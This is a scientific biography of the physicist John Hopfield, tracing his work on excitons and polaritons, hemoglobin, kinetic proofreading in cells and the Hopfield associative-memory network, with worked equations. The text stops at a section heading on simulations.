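# John Hopfield: A Scientific Biography

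## Education, posts and early work on light in crystals

John Joseph Hopfield (born 15 July 1933) is an American theoretical physicist best known for the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory. The model shows how a collection of simple artificial neurons can recover a stored pattern from a fragment of it. He received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton received the other half. Hopfield published the model at 48, after spending more than a decade on how light behaves in crystals and another on proteins and how accurately cells copy molecules.

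### Education

Hopfield's father had a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and his mother had a master's degree in physics from Mount Holyoke College, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Q&A with 2024 Nobel Laureate, Professor Emeritus John Hopfield* (2024). In *Whatever Happened to Solid State Physics?*, Hopfield (2014) recalled that his household treated physics more as a point of view than as a school subject. In this view, one could take anything apart, work out how the pieces related, and so understand quantitatively what it did. He practised on bicycles and radios.

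Hopfield applied to Swarthmore College, in Pennsylvania, with "physics or chemistry" as his intended major, because his chemistry teacher at school had been much better than his physics teacher. His adviser was William Elmore, who chaired a physics department of four. Elmore crossed out "chemistry" and said, "I don't think we need to consider chemistry," as Hopfield told The Swarthmore Phoenix in *Nobel Laureate John Hopfield ’54 H’92 on Role of Liberal Arts Foundation* (2024). Hopfield received his BA in 1954.

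By then he knew he wanted to study the physics of everyday things and their technologies. He told The Swarthmore Phoenix that he also avoided the "physics of the small" because it would have led him towards work on nuclear weapons, which he did not want to do. He chose Cornell over Princeton for his doctorate because Cornell had a group interested in solids, with two theorists, about four lines of experiment and a few courses.

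The theorist Albert Overhauser became Hopfield's supervisor. Overhauser kept a list of puzzles, most of which he had no idea how to solve. In many of them, experiments contradicted a straightforward theory. Hopfield picked one and worked on it alone. Overhauser listened and criticised, and one day told him to start writing up. Hopfield later called owning a good question the great gift of those years, and he tried to supervise his own students in the same way. He also admired Overhauser's stubbornness. Other physicists had refused to believe Overhauser's prediction about electron spins in lithium metal until experiments at the University of Illinois confirmed it, and some of them then called it trivial.

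### Posts

After finishing his doctorate in 1958, Hopfield considered two industrial laboratories, General Electric and AT&T's Bell Labs, which he thought had stronger programmes on solids than any university. He chose Bell Labs because it had a small theory group with no assigned topic, whereas General Electric placed its theorists inside groups devoted to particular topics. Hopfield wrote that, for a young theorist, joining the Bell Labs group was "a little like joining the Yankees as a pitcher". The group was only two years old. Philip Anderson, one of its three main organisers and later a Nobel laureate, recalled in *Local Moments and Localized States* (1977) that it had a charter to work in an academic manner, which was unusual for industry at the time.

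He stayed on the staff for two years. According to the American Institute of Physics' record *Hopfield, John J*, he was then at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris in 1960–61, at the University of California, Berkeley, as assistant and then associate professor from 1961 to 1964, and at Princeton as professor of physics from 1964. Hopfield does not explain in his 2014 essay why he made these three moves, but Princeton's physics department hired him for his expertise on solids.

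Accounts of his time at Bell Labs differ. The American Institute of Physics lists staff appointments for 1958–60 and 1973–89. Kleinfeld, who overlapped with him there for a decade, writes in *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience* (2024) that Hopfield left after two years but remained a consultant throughout. According to the Guggenheim Foundation's *John J. Hopfield* page, he was affiliated with Bell Labs for almost thirty years. These accounts would all be consistent if he consulted between the two staff appointments, and Hopfield mentions a consultancy with the semiconductor group in the late 1960s.

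Around 1968 he ran out of problems about solids that suited his talents, and he turned to biology. This put him at odds with his department. "They hadn't hired me to be in it," he told The Daily Princetonian, referring to Princeton's biology department. In 1979 the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) offered him a professorship in chemistry and biology. When he told Val Fitch, who chaired Princeton physics, Fitch made no counteroffer and said that leaving would be best for both sides. Hopfield sadly agreed. Princeton University's *Princeton’s John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) gives a gentler reason, that he needed more computing hardware than Princeton had. He supports this account in his own essay, where he complains that neither Princeton physics nor his group at Bell Labs had computers suited to simulating networks of neurons. But Caltech made the offer because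 of his biological work, and the physics department's indifference to that work made the offer easy to accept.

Hopfield moved to Caltech in 1980. Soon afterwards he began teaching a year-long course, The Physics of Computation, with the physicist Richard Feynman and the engineer Carver Mead, who had helped to recruit him. The course came out of their lunchtime arguments about how physics, computing and the brain were related. According to Caltech, it grew into a doctoral programme, Computation and Neural Systems, which Hopfield co-founded in 1986 and has since produced more than a hundred PhDs. Princeton University says the programme was the first of its kind and that Hopfield chaired it.

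Hopfield dates his return to Princeton to 1997. The American Institute of Physics gives the same year for his departure from Caltech, but Caltech and the Institute for Advanced Study's *John J. Hopfield* page give 1996. He joined a different department this time, molecular biology, which wanted to expand into the study of the nervous system. He thought he had strayed too far from conventional physics for any physics department to pursue him. At Princeton he recruited across departments. David Tank, a colleague from Bell Labs, joined both physics and molecular biology, and recalled deciding to come on the night Hopfield made his pitch. Hopfield became an emeritus professor in 2008, just as Tank and the psychologist Jonathan Cohen were launching the neuroscience institute he had helped to establish.

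### Solids and their excitations

Solid-state physics is the study of why solids behave as they do. Hopfield gave examples of the questions that drew people of his generation into the field, such as why iron is magnetic, why copper conducts electricity better than iron, and why clear salt crystals turn coloured under ultraviolet light.

A crystal the size of a sugar lump contains more than 10²² atoms, too many to follow one by one, so physicists look for patterns of motion that the whole material can sustain. Sound is a familiar example. Each atom only vibrates about its place, but the vibration travels through the entire crystal as a wave, and quantum mechanics requires the wave's energy to come in discrete packets. A packet behaves like a particle because it has an energy and a direction of travel and can collide with other packets, but it belongs to the whole crystal rather than to any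 one atom. Physicists call a long-lived pattern of this sort an elementary excitation.

Elementary excitations are an example of emergence, in which a large system behaves in ways that none of its parts does alone. The rigidity of a solid is another, since a single atom is neither rigid nor soft. *John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson on the 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024), a commentary on Hopfield's award, opens with Anderson's 1972 article "More is Different", which made the case for emergence. Hopfield made much the same point on the day of the Nobel announcement. He said of systems so large and complex that nobody could guess their properties from their particles that "You have to say the system contains some new physics" (Town Topics, *PU's John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics*, 2024).

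His thesis centred on the exciton, an idea that the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel introduced in 1931. In an insulating crystal, electrons fill every available state in one range of energies, the valence band, and leave the next range, the conduction band, empty. Light can lift an electron towards the empty band. The electron leaves behind an empty state, called a hole, which acts like a positive charge. The electron and hole attract each other, and if they stay bound, the pair is an exciton. It can move through the crystal, carrying energy but no net charge.

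### The thesis problem

Hopfield's puzzle was how long an exciton lasts before it gives its energy back as light. Naive theory gave either zero or infinity, depending on how one applied it.

An isolated excited atom can emit light in any direction, so its energy spreads among an enormous number of outgoing waves and never comes back. The atom therefore has a definite average lifetime. By contrast, an exciton in a perfect crystal is a wave with a particular wavelength and direction, which physicists combine in a quantity called the wave vector, k. Because the crystal repeats itself exactly, the exciton can pass its energy only to light with the same wave vector. The standard formula for decay rates fails here because it assumes that the energy can go into a great many light waves. If the energies of the exciton and the light differ at all, the formula gives a rate of zero and an infinite lifetime;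 if they match exactly, it gives an infinite rate and a lifetime of zero.

The way out was to stop treating emission as a one-way event. An exciton and a photon, the quantum of light, with the same wave vector behave like two pendulums joined by a weak spring. Set one swinging and the motion passes to the other, then back again. Neither pendulum's own swing lasts. Two combined motions do last, one with the pendulums swinging together and one with them swinging in opposition. In the simplest modern version of the calculation, a photon of energy Eₚ and an exciton of energy Eₓ, coupled with strength g, form two lasting states with energies

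E± = ½(Eₚ + Eₓ) ± ½√[(Eₚ − Eₓ)² + 4g²].

Where Eₚ and Eₓ are far apart, one state is almost pure light and the other almost pure exciton. Where they are equal, each state is half light and half exciton, and their energies differ by 2g. Laussy points out in *Hopfield58a* that Hopfield's own, fuller version combined four mathematical operators, which create and destroy the photon and the exciton. Physicists still call the weights in the mixture Hopfield coefficients.

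He published the result in *Physical Review* in 1958 as "Theory of the Contribution of Excitons to the Complex Dielectric Constant of Crystals". The dielectric constant measures how strongly a material polarizes in an electric field, which shifts its positive and negative charges apart. The paper showed that excitons are approximately bosons, the class of particles that can share a single quantum state, and that the exciton field plays the role of the polarization in the older classical theory. It also settled the paradox in favour of infinity. In a perfect crystal the mixture of light and exciton travels on, so coupling to light alone never causes absorption. Absorption also requires something to carry energy away, such as a vibration of the lattice. The theory accounted for the extra field that polarized neighbours exert on each atom, and it gave a formula that uses the area under an exciton's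 absorption peak to calculate the strength of its coupling to light.

The word "polariton" also comes from this paper, but its meaning has since shifted. Hopfield wrote that the "polarization field 'particles' analogous to photons will be called 'polaritons'", so an exciton was one kind of polariton. Physicists now use the word for the mixture of exciton and light. In *Moving boundaries*, an appreciation of Hopfield, his Princeton colleague Bialek (2024) credits him with the name in the modern sense, but Laussy's reading is closer to the original text. Either way, the paper describes the physics of the mixture. Bialek adds that the underlying idea, that a system's lasting excitations can look nothing like its microscopic constituents, was far from obvious in the late 1950s.

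The problem Hopfield solved came from a contradiction within the theory, not from an experiment. Removing the contradiction was a good reason to accept his correction, but it left open whether real crystals behave as the corrected theory predicts.

### The work with David Thomas

At Bell Labs, Hopfield struggled at first to find a new research problem. Conyers Herring, who headed the theory group, advised him to ask the experimenters what puzzled them. This led him to David Thomas, a chemist in a group devoted entirely to zinc oxide. The group had studied barium oxide for the hot cathodes of vacuum tubes, and survived by switching materials when transistors made tubes look obsolete. Hopfield and Thomas worked together for years on this family of crystals, especially cadmium sulfide, and later shared the American Physical Society's Buckley Prize for this work.

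Their best-known joint paper, from 1963, deals with spatial dispersion. The classical theory of light in crystals assumes a local response, in which the polarization at any point depends only on the electric field at that point, as if each charge were on its own separate spring. The dielectric constant then depends only on the light's frequency and the direction of its electric field.

Thomas tested this by shining light straight at the face of a crystal, held at 1.6 to 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, and measuring how much it reflected at each frequency. In *Effects of Spatial Dispersion on the Optical Properties of Crystals*, a student paper that works through the argument, Hsu (2017) describes two failures of the local theory near the lowest exciton of cadmium sulfide. The measured curve had a sharp spike that the classical calculation lacked. The curve also depended on whether the light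 travelled along the crystal's hexagonal axis or across it, although the classical theory predicted no difference.

The missing ingredient was the motion of the exciton. An exciton has a mass, m*, and a moving one has kinetic energy, so its frequency rises with its wave vector: ħω = ħω₀ + ħ²k²/2m*, where ω₀ is its frequency at rest and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. It can therefore carry energy from one place to another alongside the light. In the picture of charges on springs, Bialek explains, this amounts to adding sideways springs that join each charge to its neighbours. The refractive index n then obeys, if one neglects damping,

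n² = c²k²/ω² = ε₀ + 4πα₀ω₀² / (ω₀² + Bk² − ω²),

where c is the speed of light, ε₀ the background dielectric constant, α₀ the strength of the exciton's response, and B = ħω₀/m*. With B set to zero, the local case, each frequency gives one value of k² and so one wave inside the crystal. With B above zero the equation becomes quadratic in k², and two waves of the same frequency but different wavelengths can travel together.

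The second wave meant there were three unknowns at the surface, the reflected wave and the two waves inside the crystal, but the usual rules for electric and magnetic fields at a boundary supply only two equations. Hopfield and Thomas argued that an exciton cannot leave the crystal and must turn back at the surface, so the exciton part of the polarization must be zero there, which gave the third equation. The crystal then reflects light as if it had a single effective index, (n₁n₂ + ε₀)/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the indices of the two waves. They also calculated spectra for a more realistic surface that keeps excitons a small distance l inside the crystal, using different values of l. The extra spike appeared in the calculated spectra. Zinc telluride, a crystal with a different structure, gave a similar match.

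Others were working on the same problem. A long Soviet review by Agranovich and Ginzburg (1963) included a section on boundary conditions, and their book on spatial dispersion lists new waves near absorption lines among its main effects. Hopfield and Thomas contributed a worked theory that they compared directly with measured curves.

The match is stronger evidence against classical theory than for Hopfield and Thomas's own model. Hsu concludes that no classical theory can account for the spike, and that failure is hard to fix by adjusting numbers. But Hopfield and Thomas did not try to find the best-fitting parameters and claimed only qualitative agreement. They based their surface rule on an argument about how excitons behave, not on a separate measurement, and they could vary the distance l. Another surface rule might have produced much the same curve. Spectra can therefore show that moving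 excitons are enough to explain the data, but they leave the details at the surface uncertain. Anderson would have been less worried. He held that a simplified model which demonstrates a reasonable mechanism often settles the matter, especially if it also predicts something unexpected, and that "the perfect computation simply reproduces Nature, does not explain her". He also warned that readers may take a schematic model too literally.

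Stronger evidence for polaritons came about half a century after the thesis. If polaritons are bosons, large numbers of them should be able to collect in a single quantum state, which is called Bose–Einstein condensation, and a fluid of them might flow without friction, as a superfluid. Bialek reports observations indicating both. The fluid is unusual because it never reaches equilibrium, since light keeps leaking out and the experimenters have to replace it. These experiments provide more than a fit to a reflection curve because they test how polaritons behave in large numbers.

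Hopfield also influenced work in these years that was published without his name. Between 1961 and 1970 Anderson studied why an iron atom keeps its magnetism when dissolved in some metals but loses it in others. He also studied the related Kondo effect, in which the surrounding electrons cancel an impurity's magnetism at low temperature. Anderson later called Hopfield his "hidden collaborator" in that work. The extent of Hopfield's part rests on Anderson's word, though Anderson was giving away credit he could have kept.

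## Proteins and copying errors: theory tested by experiment

### The turn to biology

Hopfield gave several explanations for turning to biology besides running out of problems about solids. In a 2014 essay, whose abstract appears in *Hopfield on physics and biology* (2015), he said he had not thought of it as a move into biology and called it another venue for physics. When Bialek asked how he had decided to change fields, he replied that he hadn't: "I kept doing the same things and the fields moved past me." In *Making Things Compute*, a profile by the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, he recalled noticing that biologists were starting to measure things quantitatively and to explain properties by structure, as physicists had long done.

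These are recollections, most of them from thirty or more years later, and the dates of his work only partly support them. The Guggenheim Foundation describes him in 1968–69 as an authority on light and matter. ICTP places the switch in the two years after his 1969 Buckley Prize. By 1973 he had published a physical model of a protein, and in 1974 he published two papers on other processes in cells. His subject changed quickly, but his way of working changed much less. He still looked for puzzles among the experimenters at Bell Labs, modeled complicated matter as a few springs, and checked the model against the light the matter absorbed.

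In the essay that Laussy excerpts, Hopfield recalled that in the mid-1960s three other successful solid-state physicists, Leon Cooper, George Feher and Ivar Giaever, were already finding their next problems in biological systems.

### Hemoglobin

Hopfield called hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, "a simple entry" from condensed matter to biological matter. Hemoglobin and its relative myoglobin were the first proteins whose structures crystallographers worked out with X-rays, so a physicist could start from a known arrangement of atoms, much as with a crystal.

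Each hemoglobin molecule holds up to four oxygen molecules, each bound to an iron atom in a flat ring called a heme. The binding sites are far apart, yet once some oxygen has bound, the rest binds more easily. Biologists call this cooperativity, and the physiologist A. V. Hill described it in 1910. Jacques Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that it happens because the whole protein switches between two structures, one that binds oxygen weakly and one that binds it strongly.

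A little arithmetic shows how this produces cooperativity. Let L be the ratio of weak-binding to strong-binding molecules when no oxygen is present, and let c, a number below one, be the weak structure's affinity for oxygen divided by the strong structure's. Each oxygen that binds multiplies the ratio by c, so with n oxygens attached it is Lcⁿ. With illustrative values of L = 10,000 and c = 0.01, the weak structure outnumbers the strong one by 10,000 to 1 with no oxygen bound and by 100 to 1 after one oxygen binds. After two, they are equally common, and after three, the strong structure outnumbers the weak one by 100 to 1. The sites affect one another only by shifting the balance between the two structures.

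An equilibrium curve of oxygen uptake is weak evidence for this model, because schemes in which each bound oxygen alters its neighbours one at a time can give similar curves. But if the protein switches between two structures, the switching should also affect the rates at which oxygen binds and leaves. Hopfield tested this with Seiji Ogawa and Robert Shulman, who headed the biophysics department at Bell Labs according to Hopfield's Nobel lecture, *Physics is a point of view*. Bialek reports that the model worked "in great detail". The three also found that while the protein stayed in one structure, each oxygen bound independently of the others. Cooperativity appeared only when they averaged over the switching, as the model requires.

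That left the question of where the protein stores the energy that makes one structure bind more strongly than the other. In 1973 Hopfield proposed that no particular bond stores it and that the strain spreads through the whole molecule. His simplest version has two springs joining the same two points, the heme and its iron atom. One, of stiffness K₁ and resting length ℓ, represents the direct link. The other, of stiffness K₂ and resting length ℓₚ, represents everything else in the protein. The springs cannot both relax, and the strain energy left over is

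½K(ℓ − ℓₚ)², with K = K₁K₂/(K₁ + K₂).

When oxygen binds to the iron, the first spring's resting length changes by δ, and the strain energy changes by Kδ(ℓ − ℓₚ) + ½Kδ². The first term depends on ℓₚ, so if the protein's two structures have different values of ℓₚ, oxygen must bind more tightly to one than to the other.

The model reduces thousands of atoms to a spring with one stiffness and one length. Despite this simplification, it made quantitative predictions about the shape of hemoglobin's absorption spectrum and how the spectrum shifts when the protein switches structure, because stretching the spring also changes the energy levels of the heme's electrons. Bialek, an admirer, calls the model "far ahead of its time" and compares its drawing with the sideways springs of the 1963 crystal work.

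### Electron transfer

The first of the 1974 papers was about how electrons move between biological molecules, a process every cell depends on for energy. Some of these reactions continue at very low temperatures, where there should be too little heat to drive them. This suggested quantum tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over, and revived hopes among physicists that quantum mechanics had some special role in life.

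Hopfield distinguished two motions that others had confused. The electron almost always tunnels, whatever the temperature. The protein around it also has to change shape, and that motion is classical at high temperatures and quantum mechanical at low ones. The theory predicted how the reaction rate should vary with temperature, as well as new absorption bands that experimenters could look for. Hopfield did not share the grander hopes for quantum mechanics in biology. He later called its role "central but trivial", since for most purposes one can average over the fast motion of electrons and study the slower movements that remain.

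### The limit on accuracy

Two months later he published *Kinetic Proofreading*, on how cells copy molecules with so few mistakes. The idea came from magnetism. According to Physics Today's *Proofreading by biological molecules detects "typos"* (1976), Hopfield had to describe the Overhauser effect in a letter recommending Overhauser, his old supervisor, for the Buckley Prize. In this effect, strong microwaves applied to a material's electrons greatly increase the imbalance between atomic nuclei pointing up and those pointing down. The nuclei behave as if the energy difference between the two directions had grown, although it has not. Hopfield wondered whether a supply of energy could exaggerate a chemical preference in the same way.

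The preference in question is an enzyme's for the right molecule over a similar wrong one. Suppose the two are equally common, and that the enzyme has free energy G_R with the right molecule attached and G_W with the wrong one. (Free energy combines energy and entropy, and determines which states a system favours at a fixed temperature.) At equilibrium the probability of a state with free energy G is proportional to exp(−G/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Dividing the probability of the wrong state by that of the right one gives

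f₀ = exp(−G_W/kT) / exp(−G_R/kT) = exp(−ΔG/kT), where ΔG = G_W − G_R.

If both complexes turn into product at the same rate, f₀ is also the ratio of wrong products to right ones. This is the lowest ratio the enzyme can achieve with this one difference. The ratio is higher if the enzyme works so fast that wrong molecules have no time to fall off.

Adding intermediate stages does not reduce errors as long as everything stays at equilibrium. The probability of the last stage depends only on its own free energy, not on the path to it, and wrong molecules can return by any route they leave by.

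Bialek points out that base pairing, A with T and C with G, falls far short of explaining how accurately DNA is copied, though textbook explanations often stop there. The free energy difference between right and wrong pairs, ΔG, is 9.2kT, enough for an error rate of about one in 10,000. The observed rate is about one in 100 million, and reaching it by binding alone would take twice the difference, 18.4kT. For a DNA molecule of 100 million letters, the size Physics Today used, the first rate gives about 10,000 mistakes per copy and the observed rate gives about one.

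### How proofreading works

Hopfield's solution was to use the same ΔG twice. In his scheme, the enzyme first binds a molecule, and wrong ones mostly fall off, which leaves an error ratio of f₀. The enzyme then converts the bound molecule into a high-energy intermediate, using up a fuel molecule, usually ATP. The intermediate can either go on to form the finished product or leave by a discard path, which wrong molecules take much faster than right ones.

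The fuel is essential because it makes the middle step nearly irreversible. *Thermodynamic constraints* (1980) explains that the cell keeps ATP and similar molecules far out of equilibrium with their breakdown products, which drives the discard step away from the main pathway. The intermediate also has so much energy that molecules hardly ever reach it by going backwards along the discard path. Almost all the molecules that reach it have therefore passed the first check, so the second check acts on a group that is already mostly correct.

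Let p be the rate at which the intermediate becomes product, the same for right and wrong, and let q be the rate at which right molecules leave by the discard path. Wrong molecules leave at the faster rate q/f₀. A fraction p/(p + q) of the right intermediates reach the end, against p/(p + q/f₀) of the wrong ones, so the final error ratio is

f = f₀ × (p + q)/(p + q/f₀).

When q is much larger than p, the second factor approaches f₀ and the final error approaches f₀². For DNA, 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000 gives 1 in 100 million. This matches the observed error rate, though both figures are round estimates. Each further driven step can multiply the error by f₀ again, so, as Kleinfeld notes, consuming energy can in principle reduce errors to any level.

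The formula also shows how much fuel the enzyme uses. When q is large, the enzyme discards many correct molecules too, after using fuel on each one. The number of driven steps per correct product is 1 + q/p. The results below are for an f₀ of 1 in 10,000.

| Right molecules discarded at the second check | Driven steps per right product | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.1 | 1 in 9 million |
| 50% | 2 | 1 in 50 million |
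| 90% | 10 | 1 in 90 million |

Most of the benefit comes with little waste, but waste rises sharply as accuracy approaches its limit. Hopfield later made the same point in *The energy relay* (1980) about an enzyme whose second check could cut errors at most a thousandfold. Waste near that limit would be so great that the practical gain would be nearer a hundredfold.

Arthur Kornberg had already found that a bacterial enzyme that copies DNA could correct its own errors, and Paul Berg had noticed that enzymes sometimes break down wrongly matched products. Hopfield added the link between correcting errors and spending energy, which explained why cells run reactions that look useless or even harmful. Jacques Ninio, at the University of Paris, reached the same principle independently and published it in 1975. His scheme arranged the reactions somewhat differently, but the mathematics was equivalent,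 and later papers usually credit them both.

### The experiments on transfer RNA

Without a discard path, an enzyme uses the same amount of fuel per product whether the product is right or wrong. The theory predicts that an enzyme with proofreading should use far more fuel per wrong product, because nearly every attempt to make one ends in the discard path after the enzyme has used the fuel. The ratio of fuel used per wrong product to fuel used per right product is exactly the factor by which the second check reduces errors. An experimenter can therefore measure proofreading by counting ATP molecules, without knowing the rate of every step.

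In *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976) tested the theory with an enzyme from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Transfer RNA (tRNA) carries amino acids, the units of proteins, to the ribosome, where the cell assembles them into chains. Enzymes called synthetases load each kind of tRNA with its amino acid. The synthetase they chose has to load isoleucine and reject valine, which differs only in lacking one group of three atoms.

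The experiment was difficult because the enzyme also strips amino acids off loaded tRNA, and it strips valine so quickly that nobody had seen it load any. Tetsuo Yamane and the others added Tu, a bacterial protein that binds tightly to loaded tRNA and shields it. They then tracked the amino acids and the ATP with radioactive labels.

With isoleucine, loading was virtually complete within a minute, and ATP use stopped soon after. The enzyme used 1.5 ± 0.2 ATP molecules for each tRNA it loaded. With valine, it had loaded only about 1% of the tRNA after half an hour but kept breaking down ATP quickly, using 270 molecules per loaded tRNA. Dividing 270 by 1.5 gives a 180-fold reduction in errors. Earlier measurements had shown that the first check favours isoleucine by a factor of about 100. Together, the two checks allow fewer than one error in 10,000, which is below the rate of about 3 in 10,000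 at which valine replaces isoleucine in the proteins of living cells.

The group also checked for less interesting explanations. Doubling the amount of Tu did not change the result, nor did changing the ATP concentration by a factor of two. Chromatography of the loaded tRNA indicated that the valine had attached to the tRNA meant for isoleucine, not to another kind in the mixture. Physics Today reported in late 1976 that the second check cut errors by factors of 100 to 400, depending on the system. Yamane and Hopfield published further measurements in 1977.

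Fersht reached a different conclusion about the same enzyme in *Editing Mechanisms in Protein Synthesis. Rejection of Valine by the Isoleucyl-tRNA Synthetase* (1977). The enzyme first activates an amino acid by joining it to part of an ATP molecule, and only then transfers it to the tRNA. In 1974 Hopfield had suggested that activated valine drifts off the enzyme before the transfer and falls apart in the surrounding water. Fersht measured about 0.04 departures per second, too few to explain why the enzyme was breaking down 1.2 ATP molecules per second. Activated valine also has a half-life of three minutes when free in solution, but it disappeared within seconds when Fersht added tRNA to the enzyme carrying it, so the enzyme must destroy it directly.

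Fersht took this as ruling out kinetic proofreading, and his argument was convincing against the 1974 route for this enzyme. It was weaker against the general idea, because his own alternatives also had the enzyme use ATP and then discard the wrong amino acid, and he acknowledged that they fitted the 1976 data equally well. Counting ATP shows that an ATP-consuming discard path exists and how much it improves accuracy, but it cannot identify the chemical step where the discarding happens. *The tRNA identity landscape for aminoacylation and beyond*, a 2023 review, credits Hopfield and Ninio with the concept and Fersht with a two-step account, in which enzymes remove some wrong amino acids before the transfer to tRNA and others after it.

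### Beyond one enzyme

None of this showed that every accurate process in the cell works the same way. Early support from the ribosome came from Robert Thompson at Harvard Medical School, who found that proofreading improved its choice of tRNA by a factor of 50 to 100. *Many will enter, few will win* (2025) estimates that binding alone, without proofreading, would give an error rate above 5%, whereas building a chain of 300 amino acids without a mistake even half the time requires a rate below 0.2%.

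By 1980 Hopfield could point to proofreading in some bacterial DNA-copying enzymes, but few of the corresponding enzymes from animals, plants and fungi showed its usual signs. Some synthetases with similar accuracy problems did not seem to proofread either. He proposed a variant of proofreading, the energy relay, in which an enzyme stores energy from the previous molecule it processed and uses it to check the next. Such an enzyme would proofread without showing any of the usual signs.

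Readers should be wary of a theory that can explain both the presence and the absence of its own evidence, so Hopfield predicted signs specific to the relay. For example, errors should rise more than proportionally with the share of wrong molecules, and an enzyme should check the first molecule it handles after a restart less accurately than later ones. He also wrote that the anomalies he listed in known enzymes only suggested where to look for the relay and were not evidence for it.

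Later research has supported the general principle in systems very different from those Hopfield studied. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* (2024) describes proofreading in a network of DNA strands with no enzymes. It also lists natural examples that other researchers have identified, including how immune cells called T cells recognise foreign molecules.

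*Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) argues that the trade-offs in the table above, between accuracy on one side and speed and energy on the other, are not as absolute as usually thought. In the classic models, right and wrong molecules move forward at the same rate and differ mainly in how quickly they fall off. If the energy barriers between steps can vary as well, they can steer right and wrong molecules along different routes, and accuracy can improve without a matching loss of speed or increase in energy use. The trade-offs return only near the limits set by the network's reaction rates. Real proofreading networks may have little room to improve this way, because according to the same analysis they have evolved quite close to their optimum.

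In all these schemes, accuracy depends on how the reactions connect, specifically where the fuel enters and where the discard path branches off. Two enzymes with equally good binding sites can differ ten-thousandfold in accuracy for this reason alone. In his Nobel lecture, Hopfield said that the 1974 paper had led him to think about the function of reaction networks in biology "rather than the structure of the molecules themselves".

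## The Hopfield network: theory tested by simulation

### A neuroscience discussion group

Hopfield spent the winter of 1977 in Copenhagen, looking for a new problem in biology, and came home without one. Soon afterwards Francis Schmitt visited him at Princeton. Schmitt ran the Neuroscience Research Program, which held meetings of about 20 regular members and 20 invited specialists. He wanted a physicist in the group, and the relativist John Wheeler had given him Hopfield's name. When Hopfield said he knew nothing about neuroscience, Schmitt invited him to speak at a meeting on whatever interested him. Hopfield talked about the accuracy of molecular copying to an audience of neurologists, psychologists and immunologists, who understood little of it. In a 2014 essay he called the invitation "a put-up job", because Schmitt had meant to recruit him all along.

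Hopfield joined the group and learned neurobiology by sitting next to experts who patiently explained it to him. He came to think that the deepest question people could ask was how mind emerges from brain. He also thought the group would never answer it, because the answer would have to be mathematical and none of the members was at ease with mathematics.

In the autumn of 1979 Hopfield began experimenting with small networks of two-state neurons. He gave the group a talk on computing with attractors, states that a system moves towards from nearby states and then stays in. A younger member told him the talk was beautiful but had nothing to do with neurobiology. He made little progress until he could use the chemistry division's computers at Caltech.

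Hopfield described his entry into the field as "entirely accidental", but according to Bialek, he had already supervised Terrence Sejnowski's 1978 doctoral thesis on how correlated activity should change the connections between neurons.

### Spin glasses

In an ordinary magnet, each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that can point up or down. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so the material settles with nearly all of them aligned. In a spin glass, some pairs have less energy when aligned and others when opposed, in a random mixture. If all three pairs among three spins have less energy when opposed, at least one pair must still be aligned. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy, but a great many arrangements are stable, meaning that flipping any one spin would raise the energy. Hopfield knew this subject through his long association with Philip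 Anderson.

Physicists usually start with the interactions between spins and look for the stable arrangements. Hopfield instead started with the arrangements he wanted and asked which interactions would make them stable, as Haim Sompolinsky explains in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024). Each stable arrangement could then serve as a memory. Given a fragment of a memory, the network would start near the corresponding stable arrangement and recall the whole by moving to it.

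An associative memory can retrieve an item from only part of its content, whereas a conventional computer memory needs the address where the item is stored. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, illustrated this with a reference to a 1941 article by Kramers and Wannier. Entering only "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the whole reference, and even the misspelling "Vannier" should work.

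### How the network works

The network has N units, each with a state sᵢ of +1 (firing) or −1 (not firing). Hopfield mostly wrote the states as 1 and 0, but he noted the ±1 version, which makes the arithmetic simpler. A number Jᵢⱼ gives the strength of the connection between units i and j. To store a set of patterns, in which ξᵢ is the state of unit i, one sets

Jᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢξⱼ, summed over the stored patterns, with Jᵢᵢ = 0.

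Each pattern adds 1 to the connection between two units if their states match and subtracts 1 if they differ. The connections are therefore symmetric, with Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ. The rule is also local, because each connection depends only on the two units it joins. It resembles the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

To recall a pattern, the network updates its units one at a time in random order. Each unit adds up its inputs, hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ, and takes the state +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its current state.

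Hopfield assigned an energy to each state of the whole network:

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

If unit i changes by Δsᵢ while the others stay fixed, the energy changes by ΔE = −Δsᵢhᵢ. A unit only changes towards the sign of its input, so Δsᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and ΔE is negative. Since the energy can never rise and the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach a state where no unit changes.

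The argument requires units to update one at a time. For example, two units might be joined by a connection of +1, with one at +1 and the other at −1. If both update together, each takes the other's old state, and they swap values forever. If one updates first, it takes the other's state, and neither changes again.

A network of four units shows the whole process. Storing the pattern (+,+,−,−) gives J₁₂ = J₃₄ = +1, and the other four connections are −1. Now start from the damaged copy (+,−,−,−), in which the second unit is wrong. Three of the six pairs match their connections and three do not, so E = 0. The second unit's input is

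h₂ = (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +3,

so it switches from −1 to +1. This restores the pattern. The energy changes by −(2)(3) = −6, from 0 to −6. Had another unit updated first, it would have stayed where it was, because the other three already have inputs that match their states.

The mirror image (−,−,+,+) also has an energy of −6 and is just as stable, because reversing every unit leaves every product sᵢsⱼ unchanged. A starting state with two wrong units is halfway between the pattern and its mirror image. From there, the first unit to update determines which one the network reaches.

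### What the simulations showed

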